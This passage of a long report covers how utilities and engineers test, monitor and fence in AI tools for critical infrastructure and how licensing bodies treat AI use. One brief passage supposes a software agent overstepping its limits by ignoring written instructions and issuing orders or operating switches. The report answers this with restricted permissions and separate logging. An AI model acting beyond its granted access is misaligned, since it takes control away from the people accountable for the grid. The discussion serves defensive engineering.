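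Ranking each decision is safer than ranking each type of tool. Predictive maintenance has the lowest rating, but a missed fault in a transformer above dry grass could start a fire. The engineer should also rank misses and false alarms separately. CISA's fictional generator example requires false alarms to be rare. The transformer model would fail that requirement because about 93% of its alarms are false, even though it saves money at the assumed costs.

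### Evidence from the supplier

techUK's *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure*, a paper that the British technology trade association announced around the start of December 2026, notes that most organisations running such infrastructure buy AI instead of building it. The purchase is therefore a good time to demand evidence, and suppliers can reuse much of that evidence with other customers.

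For a failure-prediction model, the utility should ask which equipment, regions and years the training data covered, how the supplier defined a failure, and how the supplier separated training data from test data. The utility should also ask for counts as well as percentages, since a recall of 90% could mean that the model predicted nine failures in a test that included only ten.

CISA suggests that the contract require the supplier to disclose which AI features a product contains, where the models run, and whether the product works without a constant internet connection. CISA also suggests that the contract let the customer switch the AI features off and require the supplier to warn customers if it finds signs that the AI can give improper advice. A utility would benefit from adding a right to refuse or delay updates, because an update can make the utility's earlier tests out of date.

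EPRI's SAFERai.power project is meant to standardise this kind of evidence. According to T&D World, it will produce a framework of failure modes and levels of autonomy, templates for suppliers and utilities to document a system's risks, and an open-source assessment toolkit. The more than 25 founding members include PG&E, PJM, NERC, Microsoft and Nvidia. The framework, templates and toolkit are still plans, and EPRI has yet to show that its method separates good tools from bad ones.

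Common templates would probably help small utilities most. Stewart and colleagues observe that these utilities often lack the bargaining power to make a supplier change its product, so they may also struggle to get evidence prepared for them. Even a complete set of documents can't show how well a tool will work on a utility's own equipment, so the utility also needs to run its own tests.

### Later periods and unseen sites

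The engineer should test the model on two sets of records that the supplier has never had. Both should cover the most recent year, one at substations that also supplied training data and the other at substations that supplied none. If recall is much lower on the second set, the model has probably learned details peculiar to the first group of substations, and the utility shouldn't extend it to others yet.

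A set of test records is fully informative only the first time it is used. Suppose a supplier tries 20 versions of a model on the same 50 failures and keeps the best. If every version has a true recall of 80% and their errors are unrelated, the best will score about 90% by luck. The versions' errors will usually overlap, which makes this overestimate smaller, but the utility still needs to test the chosen version on new records to find out how good it is.

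### How many failures are enough

If the model catches 40 of the 50 failures in the test year, its measured recall is 80%. The same model might do a little better or worse in another year. A standard 95% interval contains every true recall r that differs from the measured 80% by no more than

1.96 × √(r × (1 − r) / n)

where n is the number of failures. With 50 failures, r could be anywhere from about 67% to 89%. At the lower end the model would miss 16 or 17 failures a year, and at the upper end five or six.

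The same year's data give a much more precise estimate of the false-alarm rate, because they include 9,950 healthy transformers. With 498 false alarms, the interval runs from about 4.6% to 5.4%. A test on 10,000 transformers can therefore give a supplier excellent evidence about false alarms but weak evidence about missed failures.

Proving that misses are very rare takes far more data. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of catching n failures in a row is

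(1 − m)ⁿ

If a tool's miss rate is about 3/n, it has a 5% chance of catching all n failures. An engineer who sees it catch all n can therefore be 95% confident that its miss rate is below about 3/n.

| Miss rate to rule out | Failures needed, with no misses | Time at 50 failures a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | 30 | About 7 months |
| 5% or more | 60 | About 14 months |
| 1% or more | 300 | 6 years |
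| 0.1% or more | 3,000 | 60 years |

Even these figures are optimistic. A model with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the 1% target, has only a 22% chance of catching all 300 failures. If it misses one, the utility needs about 474 failures to support the same claim, which would take more than nine years to collect. Failures in the same storm also provide less evidence than the same number of separate failures, because the model may get them all right or all wrong for the same reason.

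After six years, the fleet will have changed and the supplier will probably have replaced the model. A utility therefore has to limit the harm a dangerous error can do, because it can't wait for statistics to show that such errors are rare enough.

### Physics, simulation and other companies' data

Engineers can check an AI tool's output against physical laws without any records of past failures. Software can reject a forecast of negative demand, or a switching plan in which generation doesn't equal demand plus losses. Physics can also help identify bad data. Stewart and colleagues point out that if voltage and frequency drop together across the whole grid, the disturbance is probably real, whereas a drop in a single reading may be a sensor error. But physics checks can't catch a wrong answer that is physically possible, such as a 0.1% failure risk for a transformer that fails a week later.

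Simulation can produce faults that a utility has rarely seen, at many places on the grid. Engineers can also use it to test control software without risking a blackout. CISA recommends testing first on simple test equipment, then on a more realistic system with real hardware connected, and only then on the live system.

A simulated test can't include a problem that nobody thought to simulate. Stewart and colleagues also caution that inaccuracies in simulated data can add up to around 10%. If a simulation with that much error puts 285 megawatts on a line rated at 300, the true flow could be over 310. Running the simulation more often doesn't fix this. Ten thousand simulated failures would give a narrow interval for recall on simulated failures, but recall on real failures could still be different.

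Utilities can get a larger sample by pooling their real failures. Ten utilities with 50 failures each would have 500 in a year, and a recall of 80% would have an interval of about 76% to 83%. That interval applies to the group as a whole, and the tool may do much worse at one utility. If its recall were 83% at nine of the utilities and only 53% at the tenth, the average would still be 80%, and the tenth could greatly overestimate how many of its own failures the tool catches. Each utility should look at its own failures as well as the total, and check whether its equipment, climate and maintenance resemble those of the others.

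### Rare and faulty inputs

An engineer can test how bad data affects a model by corrupting the inputs in cases the model gets right. For example, the engineer could rerun the 40 failures that the model detected, but with the oil-temperature reading stuck at 55°C. If the model now detects only 28, the other 12 detections depended on that sensor. The utility should then stop using the model's score whenever the sensor fails its own check.

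Other tests might remove readings, shift a clock by an hour, swap the records of two transformers, or enter temperatures in Fahrenheit. Before each test, the engineer decides whether the tool should still give the right answer, raise an alert, or give no answer. The test should include the software that cleans the data. Stewart and colleagues note that a zero in control-room data may mean that a sensor is offline, and that a 0.2 hertz drop in grid frequency is a major event, although software could easily treat such a small change as noise.

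Rare conditions are harder to test because there may be no records of them. An engineer can still feed the tool a load higher than any in its training data and check that it warns the user. The grid agent that Tjhay and colleagues tested coped well with random errors but failed when another program searched for the most damaging ones, so the engineer should run both kinds of test on a tool with much authority.

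### Shadow operation

In shadow operation, a tool runs on live data but nobody acts on its output. Stewart and colleagues recommend some months of shadow operation before people use a tool's advice. This period can reveal problems that rarely appear in tests on stored records, such as data that arrive late or software that stops overnight.

The utility should store each prediction with the time and model version, so that nobody can revise it later. The staff who make the real decisions shouldn't see the predictions, or the comparison will partly measure the tool's influence on them.

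Stewart and colleagues suggest 99% correct recommendations as an example of a success criterion. A program that never raised an alarm would meet this criterion on the transformer fleet, so the utility needs separate pass marks for recall and for false alarms.

The utility should also compare the tool with its current practice. Suppose 25 transformers fail during six months of shadow operation, and the utility already sends a crew when a gas reading passes a fixed limit.

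| | Gas limit gave a warning | Gas limit gave no warning |
|---|---|---|
| Tool raised an alarm | 12 | 8 |
| Tool raised no alarm | 2 | 3 |

The tool caught 20 failures and the gas limit caught 14. Only the ten failures that one method caught and the other missed help show which is better, and the tool caught eight of those. If the methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would still happen about 11% of the time, so six months of data isn't quite enough to tell which is better. The gas limit caught two failures that the tool missed, which is a good reason to keep using both.

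If the tool gives a credible warning of danger during the trial, an engineer can't leave the public at risk to protect the trial's statistics. The utility can decide in advance that warnings above a certain level go to a reviewer outside the trial, who may send a crew. If the crew removes the transformer, someone should examine it, or a correct warning will count as a false alarm.

Shadow operation can't show how people will behave once they rely on the tool. It is also a limited test of a tool that will control equipment, because the tool's commands never reach the grid and nobody sees how they would have changed the next measurements. After shadow operation, Stewart and colleagues recommend an advisory period in which people approve each recommendation, and only later closed-loop use for specific functions.

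### Why a second model is a weak check

A utility that trains a second model to catch the first one's errors may catch few of them if both models are trained on the same readings. Suppose each model misses ten of the year's 50 failures, and eight of the first model's ten gave no sign in the readings. The second model will miss those eight too, so about eight failures a year will get past both models. If their errors were independent, only about two would.

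The second model also raises false alarms. If each model has a 5% false-alarm rate and their false alarms overlap only by chance, sending a crew whenever either raises an alarm will produce about 970 false alarms instead of 498. At $5,000 each, the extra inspections cost nearly $2.4 million. They prevent about two more failures, worth $1 million.

Stewart and colleagues recommend using several models with different designs. The testing company Nemko also lists voting between AI models as a way to reduce risk. A different design can help when the design causes the error, as when a decision tree can't forecast a load higher than any in its training data. It won't help if both models learned from the same mislabelled repairs or receive data from the same stuck sensor. A utility can measure the overlap by comparing the failures each model missed. If each missed ten and eight are the same, the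 second model is a poor check on the first.

A better check uses different information, such as a laboratory test of the transformer's oil or an inspection by an engineer who has not seen the transformer's score.

### Limits and a fallback

A rule-based limit can block an unsafe command whatever the model's output. In the example of the two 100-megawatt lines that supply a 150-megawatt load, a local generator produces 50 megawatts so that either line can fail safely. If a learned controller issued a command to cut the generator to 20 megawatts to save fuel, the lines would have to carry 130 megawatts between them, and if one failed, the other would be overloaded. A separate program can block any command that raises the total on the lines above 100 megawatts, using only the load, the generator's output and the lines' ratings.

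Engineers used a similar idea in the 1990s for digital upgrades at nuclear plants, according to *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* (2025), a briefing from a working group of equipment suppliers with Tim Roxey, a former security chief at NERC. The programs were too large for anyone to prove that they would always behave correctly. For certain very high-impact systems, engineers therefore put a simple logic device around the complex system and tested the simple device completely. If a protective device has eight yes-or-no inputs, an engineer can test all 256 combinations, but a learned model with 14 inputs, each with 100 possible values, has 10²⁸ combinations, too many to test.

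The briefing also draws a "bright line" between machine learning that always gives the same output for the same input and generative AI, which may not. It rules out generative AI for autonomous control where the consequences are high, unless a person makes the final decision. This restriction is sensible, but a repeatable model, though easier to test, can still make the same error every time, such as underestimating the load on a hot evening.

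A controller can also cause harm by doing nothing, so blocking commands isn't enough. If the load rises to 170 megawatts and the controller leaves the generator at 50, the lines carry the other 120 megawatts, and there is no command to block. The protective program must monitor the grid as well as the commands, and start a fallback when a limit is near. In this case the fallback has to raise the generator's output, because freezing the last setting would leave the grid in danger.

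Stewart and colleagues recommend returning control to people or to a conservative rule-based system when the output is abnormal or the model reports low confidence. They add that some utilities run "watchdog" programs that check the input data for problems and track how long the model takes to respond. Low confidence is the weakest of these triggers, because a model can be confident but wrong about a situation unlike any in its training data. Missing data and late answers are easier to detect reliably.

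Their paper also suggests that a utility can relax a rule-based check as trust in the AI grows. This seems a mistake if the check takes few resources to run, because a year without a blocked command may mean only that the dangerous situation the check guards against has not come up yet.

### Approval, monitoring and updates

The approval should record the model version, the equipment and conditions it covers, the test results, the known weaknesses, the limits, and the person who can suspend it. It should also have an expiry date, so that the tool doesn't stay in service merely because nobody has reviewed it.

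CISA advises companies to list every AI component and everything that depends on it, to record inputs and outputs, and to set thresholds for going back to a system without AI. In its example of a predictive maintenance tool, statistical process control detects unusual predictions. The same method works for alarm counts. Suppose a utility's tool normally raises 45 alarms a month. If alarms were independent, the standard deviation would be √45, or about 6.7. With limits set at three standard deviations, the utility would investigate any month with fewer than 25 alarms or more than 65. An unusually quiet month could mean that sensors have failed. Real alarms tend to cluster in bad weather, so the utility should widen the limits to match the variation it saw in shadow operation.

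Inspecting transformers that had no alarm is a very expensive way to find missed failures. In the example fleet, 10 of 9,462 such transformers fail in a year, so crews would have to inspect about 950 at random to find one. The utility would do better to investigate every failure that came without an alarm and use its spare inspections on transformers just below the alarm threshold.

Stewart and colleagues suggest retraining or revalidating a model perhaps once a year, and after major changes to the grid. The utility should also repeat the tests when anyone changes the threshold, the data source or the data-cleaning software, since any of these changes can alter the results even if the model stays the same.

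An update can catch more failures overall and still miss some that the old version caught. Suppose the old version caught 40 of 50 stored failures and the new one catches 43. The new version might catch seven that the old one missed and miss four that the old one caught. If those four were all in the same make of transformer, the utility may want to keep the old version for that make. If the supplier has since trained the tool on the stored failures, though, the utility needs new ones for the test. It should run the new version in shadow operation beside the old one, and keep the old one ready to restore.

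Software agents can take actions that nobody tested, so their permissions should also be limited. An agent that drafts work orders should be able to read maintenance records and save drafts, but its account should not allow it to issue orders or operate switches. A written instruction is a weaker safeguard because the agent may not follow it. CISA recommends logging AI decisions under an identity separate from those of people and other machines, so that investigators can tell which one acted. It also prefers systems that send data out of the control network over those that give the AI lasting access to it.

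### What is binding and what people have tried

Companies don't have to follow most of this advice. Under CISA's guidance, all action is voluntary, and the Idaho National Laboratory white paper contains recommendations. The briefing on AI risks isn't an official position of the International Society of Automation, even though the society supported the work. Stewart and colleagues report that AI is not widely regulated in the electricity sector and that there is no standard way to test whether it is safe for the grid. NERC's mandatory standards still apply to utilities that use AI, but Stewart and colleagues think those standards don't fully address its particular risks.

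In Britain, techUK wants the government to map where critical infrastructure uses AI and who is responsible for it. It also wants criteria for when decisions made with AI need extra safeguards, and it favours continuous monitoring over one-off assessments. It would leave the rules to existing sector regulators rather than put them in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Its members include companies that sell technology, which have an interest in both lighter regulation and customers' trust.

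The most demanding technical standards concern functional safety, which depends on a control system acting correctly, for example by closing a valve when the pressure gets too high. The main one is IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, or IEC 61508. A law, regulator or contract can make it binding. The standard has four safety integrity levels. To meet the lowest, a safety function that rarely has to act must fail fewer than one in ten of the times it is needed, and each higher level is ten times stricter. By the 3/n rule, a learned model would need to catch about 30 failures without a miss to support the first level on its record alone, 300 for the second and 3,000 for the third.

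The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010. In *Standards Development*, the 61508 Association says it expects the next edition in early 2027, and on 1 June 2026 IEC registered the final text of the software part for formal approval. The draft of part 1 that the British standards body BSI released for comment sorts AI software into classes. The standard would apply on its own to class I, but to class II only together with the extra requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440. For class III, the draft's scope mentions only the hardware that runs the software.

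ISO/IEC's technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) describes methods for using AI inside a safety function, for guarding AI-controlled equipment with safety functions that don't use AI, and for using AI to help design safety functions. TS 22440 covers the same three uses, and *Artificial intelligence*, the page on part 1 from the German standards body DIN, describes it as a set of requirements. Part 3, which gives examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026. An engineer who wants to put a learned model inside a safety function may therefore have to justify much of the method from first principles.

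Guarding the model with conventional protection is easier to justify than the rest of the procedure, because engineers have decades of experience with relays and other simple protective devices and less with the other steps. PJM tested several tools and dropped some before they reached operators, which shows that trials can stop a purchase or a project in time. PG&E's published results leave out missed failures, so other utilities can't use those results to set a minimum recall.

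## What professional bodies ask of engineers who use AI

Engineers who have tested a tool thoroughly must also satisfy their licensing body, which can suspend or cancel their licence. Since 2024, licensing bodies and engineering societies in several countries have published advice on AI. They all hold the engineer responsible for the result, but they differ on how well the engineer must understand the tool, what the client should know, and which records to keep.

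### Rules, guidance and policy positions

Most of the binding rules are general and apply to AI as they do to any other method. In North Carolina, the state board requires licence holders to practise only where they are competent, and to notify those affected when someone overrules their judgement and endangers the public. According to *Ethics Program 2026* (2026), a course from the state's transport department (NCDOT), the board can restrict an engineer's area of practice, require more education, or order a new examination. An engineer who relies on an AI tool without understanding it risks these penalties, as does any engineer who takes on work beyond their training.

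The most detailed guidance on how engineers should apply their profession's rules to AI comes from Canada. Engineers and Geoscientists BC's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Professional Practice* (2024) is an advisory for engineers who use other companies' AI tools. It builds on the regulator's binding bylaws on supervision, checking and records. Ontario's regulator, Professional Engineers Ontario, adopted the same text as a guideline under the same title in 2025, but told its engineers to refer to Ontario's laws instead of British Columbia's. Some requirements that are backed by bylaws in British Columbia may therefore not be backed by bylaws in Ontario.

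PEGNL's *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI in Professional Work* (2026) comes closest to a rule. PEGNL, which licenses engineers in Newfoundland and Labrador, uses "must" throughout and warns that engineers who don't follow its guidelines could face discipline. APEGA, Alberta's regulator, gives milder advice in *Guidance for Registrants Regarding the Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025), as does Engineering New Zealand in *AI in professional practice* (July 2025). Engineers Europe, a federation that doesn't license anyone itself, offers guidance in its *Advice Note to the Engineering Community in an era of AI* (July 2026).

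NSPE, the US society, doesn't issue licences either. Its Board of Ethical Review applies the society's code of ethics to particular cases, and NSPE's *Board of Ethical Review Cases* warns that the opinions are not legal advice. The board's opinion on AI is Case 24-2, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, which NSPE announced in the September 2025 issue of its newsletter, *PE Matters*.

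*Policy Statement 573* (2024) sets out the views of the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE) but creates no duty. ASCE believes that AI can't be held accountable and can't replace a licensed engineer's judgement. It wants engineers to stay responsible for operations and maintenance as well as design, but it doesn't tell them how to check an AI tool.

### The same questions, body by body

The table compares the five texts that answer most of the practical questions.

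| | NSPE, Case 24-2 | Engineers and Geoscientists BC | PEGNL | Engineers Europe | Engineering New Zealand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Ethics opinion | Guidance, based on binding bylaws | Guidance, with discipline possible | Guidance | Guidance |
| Who is responsible | Engineer in responsible charge | Engineer | Engineer; firms must also set policies | Engineer who approves the work | Engineer |
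| Competence | Qualified in the technical field | Able to identify the tool's risks | Understands the tool and its limits | Working knowledge of how such tools operate | Able to correct the tool's errors |
| Depth of review | At least as thorough as for human work | Documented checks; second engineer for high-risk work | Independent verification of outputs | Depends on risk; independent review for high-risk uses | All key outputs |
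| Telling the client | Optional unless the contract requires it | No explicit rule; consider sharing the risks | Required when AI materially affects the work | No specific rule | Consent before using AI on project data |
| Records | Citations of technical sources | Tool version, tests, inputs and outputs, for at least 10 years | Tool version, AI's role, sources and checks | AI's influence on technical decisions, with links to source data | Where and how the engineer used AI |
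| Confidential data | Client's permission before uploading | Check the licence terms | Protect client information | Follow data-protection rules and contracts | None in public tools |

The sharpest conflict is over how well engineers must understand the AI they use. Where safety or the environment is at risk, Engineers and Geoscientists BC tells engineers not to rely on AI unless they understand "the underlying processes and reasoning behind the AI system's output". Taken literally, this rules out most neural networks for safety work, since even their developers can't fully explain a particular result. But its advisory also lists predictive maintenance among ordinary uses of AI. The regulator may only mean that engineers should know what kind of model it is, what data it learned from, and whether the result makes physical sense, in which case the wording is much too strong.

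PEGNL accepts that engineers often can't inspect a tool's internal logic. In those cases it asks for closer professional oversight and an independent review of the outputs. This is more workable, but PEGNL lets engineers verify outputs by "traditional methods or professional judgment", and a busy engineer could claim that a quick glance was professional judgment.

APEGA wants engineers to treat an AI result the same way as one from software, a calculator or a lookup table. Engineers are equally responsible for all of these results, but the results don't all need the same amount of checking. Once an engineer has confirmed an entry in a lookup table, they can keep relying on it, whereas a language model may give a different answer the next time it is asked the same question.

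Engineers and Geoscientists BC distinguishes static AI, which its developers lock after training, from dynamic AI, which keeps learning in use. Engineers may have to validate dynamic AI each time they use it. The advisory describes static AI as giving identical outputs for identical inputs, but a locked language model can give different outputs if it selects words partly at random, so engineers should check its output each time too.

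### Evidence, records and confidential data

Of these bodies, only PEGNL asks for different evidence for different types of tool. For a model built in-house, engineers must be able to show where the data came from, how they checked the data and outputs, and how a qualified professional reviewed the results. For a tool built on a large language model, whose developer seldom discloses the training data, they must instead show that the vendor is reputable, that the tool suits the task, and that they reviewed its outputs more closely. If the tool looks up documents before it answers, they must also record those documents and assess their quality.

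A purchased failure-prediction model fits neither description well, because the firm didn't build it and it usually isn't a language model. An engineer would be wise to ask the vendor for the evidence that PEGNL expects for an in-house model, since a vendor that trained its model on utilities' failure records should know where those records came from.

PEGNL also says that engineers should use tools whose data are "complete, representative, and free from material bias". No utility's failure records fit that description, because crews replace many transformers before they fail. An honest engineer would describe the gaps and explain why the model is still useful. PEGNL's minimum steps for verifying a tool include compliance with ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how organisations manage AI. A company could comply and still have an inaccurate model, so the most important step on PEGNL's list is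 running the tool on problems with known answers.

Engineers Europe sorts uses of AI into three levels of risk. Improving the clarity of a text is low-risk and needs only a basic review. Preliminary analysis is medium-risk, and a competent engineer should check it against known data or calculations. Anything that affects a design decision, safety or formal approval is high-risk and needs formal verification and independent review. The level is hard to decide before anyone knows what the tool did. Tidying the wording of a specification sounds low-risk, but the chatbot in Longo and colleagues' example altered standard text that the reviewing engineer didn't check.

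Engineers and Geoscientists BC has the most specific rules on records. Engineers may not need to document AI's help with grammar, but if AI produces results or design decisions, they must keep the same records as if they had done the calculations themselves, for at least ten years after the project ends. By then the vendor may have withdrawn the model, so a note of its name and version may not be enough to repeat the calculation. The engineer should also save the inputs, the outputs and an independent check that doesn't need the model.

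Engineering New Zealand tells engineers to keep confidential client data out of public AI tools. For sensitive work, it suggests "open-source AI like LLaMA 2 or GPT4". GPT-4 is not open-source, and an engineer who used it for this work would be sending the client's data to an outside company. A safer rule is to find out where the data go, who can read them, and whether the vendor may train on them.

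Engineering New Zealand's advice on copyright is more useful. An engineer who buys a New Zealand standard may read it but may not upload it to an AI tool, even a private one, without written permission. The organisation suggests giving the tool a human-written summary instead. If that summary omits a clause on wind load, the tool may approve a design that breaks the clause, so the engineer still has to check the result against the standard.

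### Britain and Australia

In February 2026, the Engineering Council and the Royal Academy of Engineering updated the ethical principles that British engineering institutions use as the core of their codes of conduct. The Academy's *Ethical guidance update* describes a new fifth principle, which makes engineers responsible for anticipating the wider consequences and misuse of technology. Where harm could be serious or irreversible, they should take proportionate precautions. This principle is a reason to limit an AI tool that controls a substation, but engineers need other guidance to decide what the limit should be. The Engineering Council also took part in an earlier review, but the recommendations in its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Working Group Close-out Report and Recommendations* (2025) mainly concern education and applications for registration.

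CIBSE, the British institution for engineers who design heating, ventilation and other building services, is working on more specialised advice. Its working group includes engineers, architects, an AI lawyer and people from AI start-ups, according to CIBSE Journal's *CIBSE assembles AI working group to shape future of building services*. FM Business Daily's *Shaping the future of building services in 2026* (2026) reported in March that the group was developing a framework for validation and accountability. *CIBSE publishes position statement on responsible AI in building engineering* (Traviss, 2026) reported that CIBSE published a position statement in November on AI's opportunities, risks and safeguards. The statement is a policy position, so it doesn't bind members as a rule of conduct would.

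*Responsible use of AI elevates surveyors' professional judgement*, from the British surveyors' body RICS, describes a professional standard that took effect on 9 March 2026 and covers any AI output with a material impact on a surveyor's service. PEGNL uses a similar test for when to tell clients about AI. Neither test has an obvious boundary. If a learned model ranks 1,000 possible outages and an engineer runs only the worst 50 through conventional software, the client sees only conventional results, even though the model's ranking determined which outages were left out. The ranking seems material enough to disclose.

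Engineers Australia (2024) called for codes of conduct on AI in professional practice, but no Australian regulator appears to have issued a practice guideline on it. Queensland's engineers can consult their board's general rules on supervision, which are also relevant to the hardest question in the American opinion.

### NSPE's Case 24-2

In Case 24-2, an environmental engineer must both write a report on a groundwater contaminant and design changes to a site's groundwater infrastructure. The engineer is technically strong but a less confident writer, and the mentor who used to review the engineer's drafts has retired.

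The engineer enters the client's information into an AI program, which drafts the report after a few prompts. The engineer checks key facts against journal articles, searches for copied wording, makes small edits, and submits the report as a sealed draft. For the plans and specifications, the engineer uses an AI drafting tool that is new to the market and that the engineer has never used. The engineer gives the result only a cursory review and adjusts a few elements to suit the site. The client is satisfied with the report, apart from some small edits, but remarks that it seems to have two authors. In the plans, the client finds misaligned dimensions and missing safety features that local regulations require.

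The board reached three conclusions:

- Using AI for the report was partly ethical. The engineer was competent and checked the text thoroughly, but uploaded private information without the client's permission and left out technical citations.
- Using AI for the design was not unethical in itself, but the engineer failed to maintain responsible charge before sealing the documents, and that was unethical.
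- The engineer had no duty to tell the client about the AI unless the contract required it, although engineers should consider doing so when AI plays a significant role.

The board reasoned by analogy with its earlier cases. In Case 90-6, it had allowed engineers to seal documents produced with computer-aided drafting and design if the work was done under their direction and control. It cited Case 98-3, about an engineer with a design CD-ROM, to warn that technology must not replace judgement. It then compared an AI tool to an engineering intern, reasoning that an engineer should give either one guidelines and constraints, challenge the work it produces, and understand that work before accepting it.

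The opinion is not clear about whether engineers must disclose their use of AI. In its discussion, the board argues that AI "fundamentally shaped" both documents, so the engineer should have disclosed it as part of the duty to give credit. But the board's third conclusion is that the engineer had no duty to disclose it. An engineer can avoid the problem by telling the client, which takes little effort and might have prevented the suspicion in this case.

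The board also describes the software as open-sourced and treats uploading data to it as making the data public. But "open-source" refers to a program's code and doesn't determine whether users' data stay private. An engineer can run open-source software on an office computer without sharing anything, while a closed commercial service may store everything the engineer types.

### Can an AI-generated design meet the test?

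NSPE doesn't count reviewing finished documents as responsible charge. An engineer who types one sentence, receives a complete design and checks it for a week would therefore seem not to be in responsible charge, however good the check. Yet in Case 24-2 the board accepted that a report was under the engineer's direction and control because the engineer reviewed it thoroughly after AI had drafted it. The design in that case didn't meet the standard because the engineer gave it only a cursory review, so the board never had to decide whether a thorough review of the design would have been enough.

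In Queensland, an unregistered person may do engineering work under a registered engineer's direct supervision. According to Mondaq's *Board takes regulatory action against engineers in Queensland*, the registered engineer must direct the work, oversee it as it happens, evaluate it, and take full responsibility for it. Checking a finished design covers only the evaluation. The rules concern people, but an engineer could apply the same steps to an AI tool.

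Suppose an engineer wants an AI tool to design a steel floor with 600 beams. Before using it, the engineer works out the loads from the building's purpose and the design code, decides where the columns may go, sets a limit on sagging, and lists the ways a beam could fail. The tool proposes several layouts. Before it sizes the beams, the engineer chooses a layout and explains why, perhaps rejecting a cheaper one because its beams would have no sideways bracing during construction.

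The engineer then runs conventional software on the chosen layout, using loads from his or her own notes instead of the AI tool. The engineer also checks the largest beams by hand and goes through the local regulations item by item, which would probably have exposed the missing safety features in Case 24-2. The project file shows what the engineer decided at each stage. At the end, the engineer should be able to explain the loads, the layout and the choice of beams without referring to the tool.

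This seems to satisfy NSPE, because the engineer made the main decisions and the tool did the work between them, much as a good engineer would supervise an intern. But an intern can tell the engineer which assumption they were unsure of, and after a year together the engineer knows what kind of mistakes that intern makes, whereas a software update can change a tool's typical mistakes overnight.

With this method, AI can reduce the total work on each design without increasing the number of designs one engineer can take charge of. Suppose the engineer in charge normally spends eight hours on each design and assistants spend 40. If AI cuts the assistants' share to two hours, the total falls from 48 hours to ten, a cut of nearly 80%. But the engineer still needs eight hours for each design, so can take charge of only five in a 40-hour week. If a firm wanted the same engineer to seal 50 a week,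 each would get 48 minutes, which is probably too little time to direct and check the design of a building.

Using fewer types of beam greatly reduces checking time. At 20 minutes a beam, checking all 600 beams individually would take 200 hours. If the floor uses only 30 types, checking the most heavily loaded beam of each type takes 10 hours. An AI tool told to use as little steel as possible might make every beam slightly different, so each would need its own check. The engineer can limit the tool to 30 types from the start, which would use a little more steel but save 190 hours of checking.

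Checking a random sample of beams is not enough to decide whether the floor is safe. If an engineer checks 60 of the 600 beams and finds no errors, nearly 30 of the others could still be wrong at the usual 95% confidence level. Conventional software can check every beam, so the engineer should use sampling to look for misunderstandings, such as a wrong assumption about bracing.

The test is harder to apply to tools that produce results continuously. An engineer can't take part in each of 10,000 transformer scores every month, but can take charge of the procedure by setting the alarm threshold, the conditions of use and the fallback, and by reviewing the failures that the model misses. Florida counts operating and maintenance procedures among engineering decisions, which supports this approach. PEGNL's guideline explicitly covers monitoring and control systems, but neither PEGNL nor NSPE gives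 a worked example of one. Case 24-2 is about documents that a client can read and send back. An opinion on an engineer who approved a model but never saw most of its outputs would be more useful to a utility.

### Engineers outside the licensing rules

All these duties apply to people who hold a licence, but many of the engineers who run infrastructure don't need one. American states commonly exempt engineers who work on their own employer's products or systems. California, for example, exempts engineering work, other than civil engineering, that public utilities and industrial companies do in connection with their own systems, products and services. An unlicensed electrical engineer at a Californian utility can therefore set the alarm threshold for thousands of transformers without answering to the state's licensing board, and the developer who sold the utility the model will often be exempt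 too.

After the 2018 gas explosions in the Merrimack Valley in Massachusetts, which followed work on a utility's gas mains, the NTSB urged the state to end its licence exemption for public utility work and to require a professional engineer's seal on utilities' engineering drawings. The explosions seem to weaken the usual argument for such exemptions, which is that companies are already liable for what their staff do and that utilities also answer to safety regulators.

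In Queensland, by contrast, engineers must register even if they provide services only to their own employer, unless they work under a registered engineer's direct supervision (Queensland Rail, *Fact Sheet About Engineering Registration Requirements in Queensland*). The only other exception is for work that follows a prescriptive standard, and the maximum penalty for unregistered practice is 1,000 penalty units, the measure the state uses to set fines (Institute of Public Works Engineering Australasia Queensland, 2019). Under these rules, a railway that uses an AI model to plan its track repairs would need a registered engineer to take responsibility for any engineering decisions.

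A utility can also assign a licensed engineer to approve each AI tool and give that engineer the power to suspend it, even where the law would let someone without a licence do the job. PEGNL asks firms that hold its permits to have policies on approved tools, check the quality of AI outputs, conduct regular audits and provide training. An exempt utility could adopt the same measures.

### Should the people who build AI need a licence?

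NSPE's policy position is that people who design, develop, deploy or oversee AI systems with a direct impact on public safety should meet the same standards as licensed engineers. NSPE argues that licensing would ensure they have the necessary qualifications, experience and accountability. It also wants other technical staff on these projects to follow the same ethical standards.

The best argument for licensing developers is that they would risk losing their licence if they approved unsafe work, which gives them a reason to refuse. An unlicensed developer under pressure to release an unsafe controller can resign or obey, while a licensed one could also object that signing it off would break the profession's rules. In a state such as North Carolina, the licensed developer would also have a duty to notify those affected if a manager overruled that judgement. Licensing would also end the odd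 arrangement in which a licensed engineer is accountable for a model whose developers are accountable only to their employer.

But a licence is useful only if its examination tests the right knowledge. Engineering examinations cover subjects such as structures and power systems, and someone could pass one without knowing how repairs hide failures in training data. NCEES introduced a software engineering examination in 2013 but dropped it in 2019, after fewer than 100 people had taken it. A machine learning examination might attract more candidates if the law required it, but examiners would struggle to keep it up to date.

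Deciding who would need the licence is also hard. A failure-prediction tool may combine an open-source library by volunteers, a general-purpose model from one company, training data from ten utilities and an interface from another vendor. "Develop" could cover all these people or only the last few. Many would live outside the state or the country, so a state board could do little about them. A strict rule might also keep out capable developers, raise costs and increase demand for the licensed engineers NSPE represents. NSPE's position includes no evidence that licensing would prevent accidents, and its interest in that demand is a reason to ask for some, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

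Alberta already has part of what NSPE wants, because APEGA requires licensed engineers who create AI products in their practice to validate and authenticate them under the same standard as other professional work. The rule removes the need to decide who counts as an AI developer, but a company can avoid the duty by giving the work to unlicensed people.

A narrower proposal from NSPE seems more practical. When the US Office of Management and Budget asked for comments on a draft AI memorandum, NSPE objected to relying on voluntary standards and recommended third-party verification, with a professional engineer in responsible charge of evaluating the risk. Only the person who approves the system for a dangerous use would need a licence. That person would still need access to the vendor's data and an understanding of machine learning, or a colleague who has one. But a regulator could identify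 one engineer for each power plant or railway much more easily than everyone who wrote code for it.

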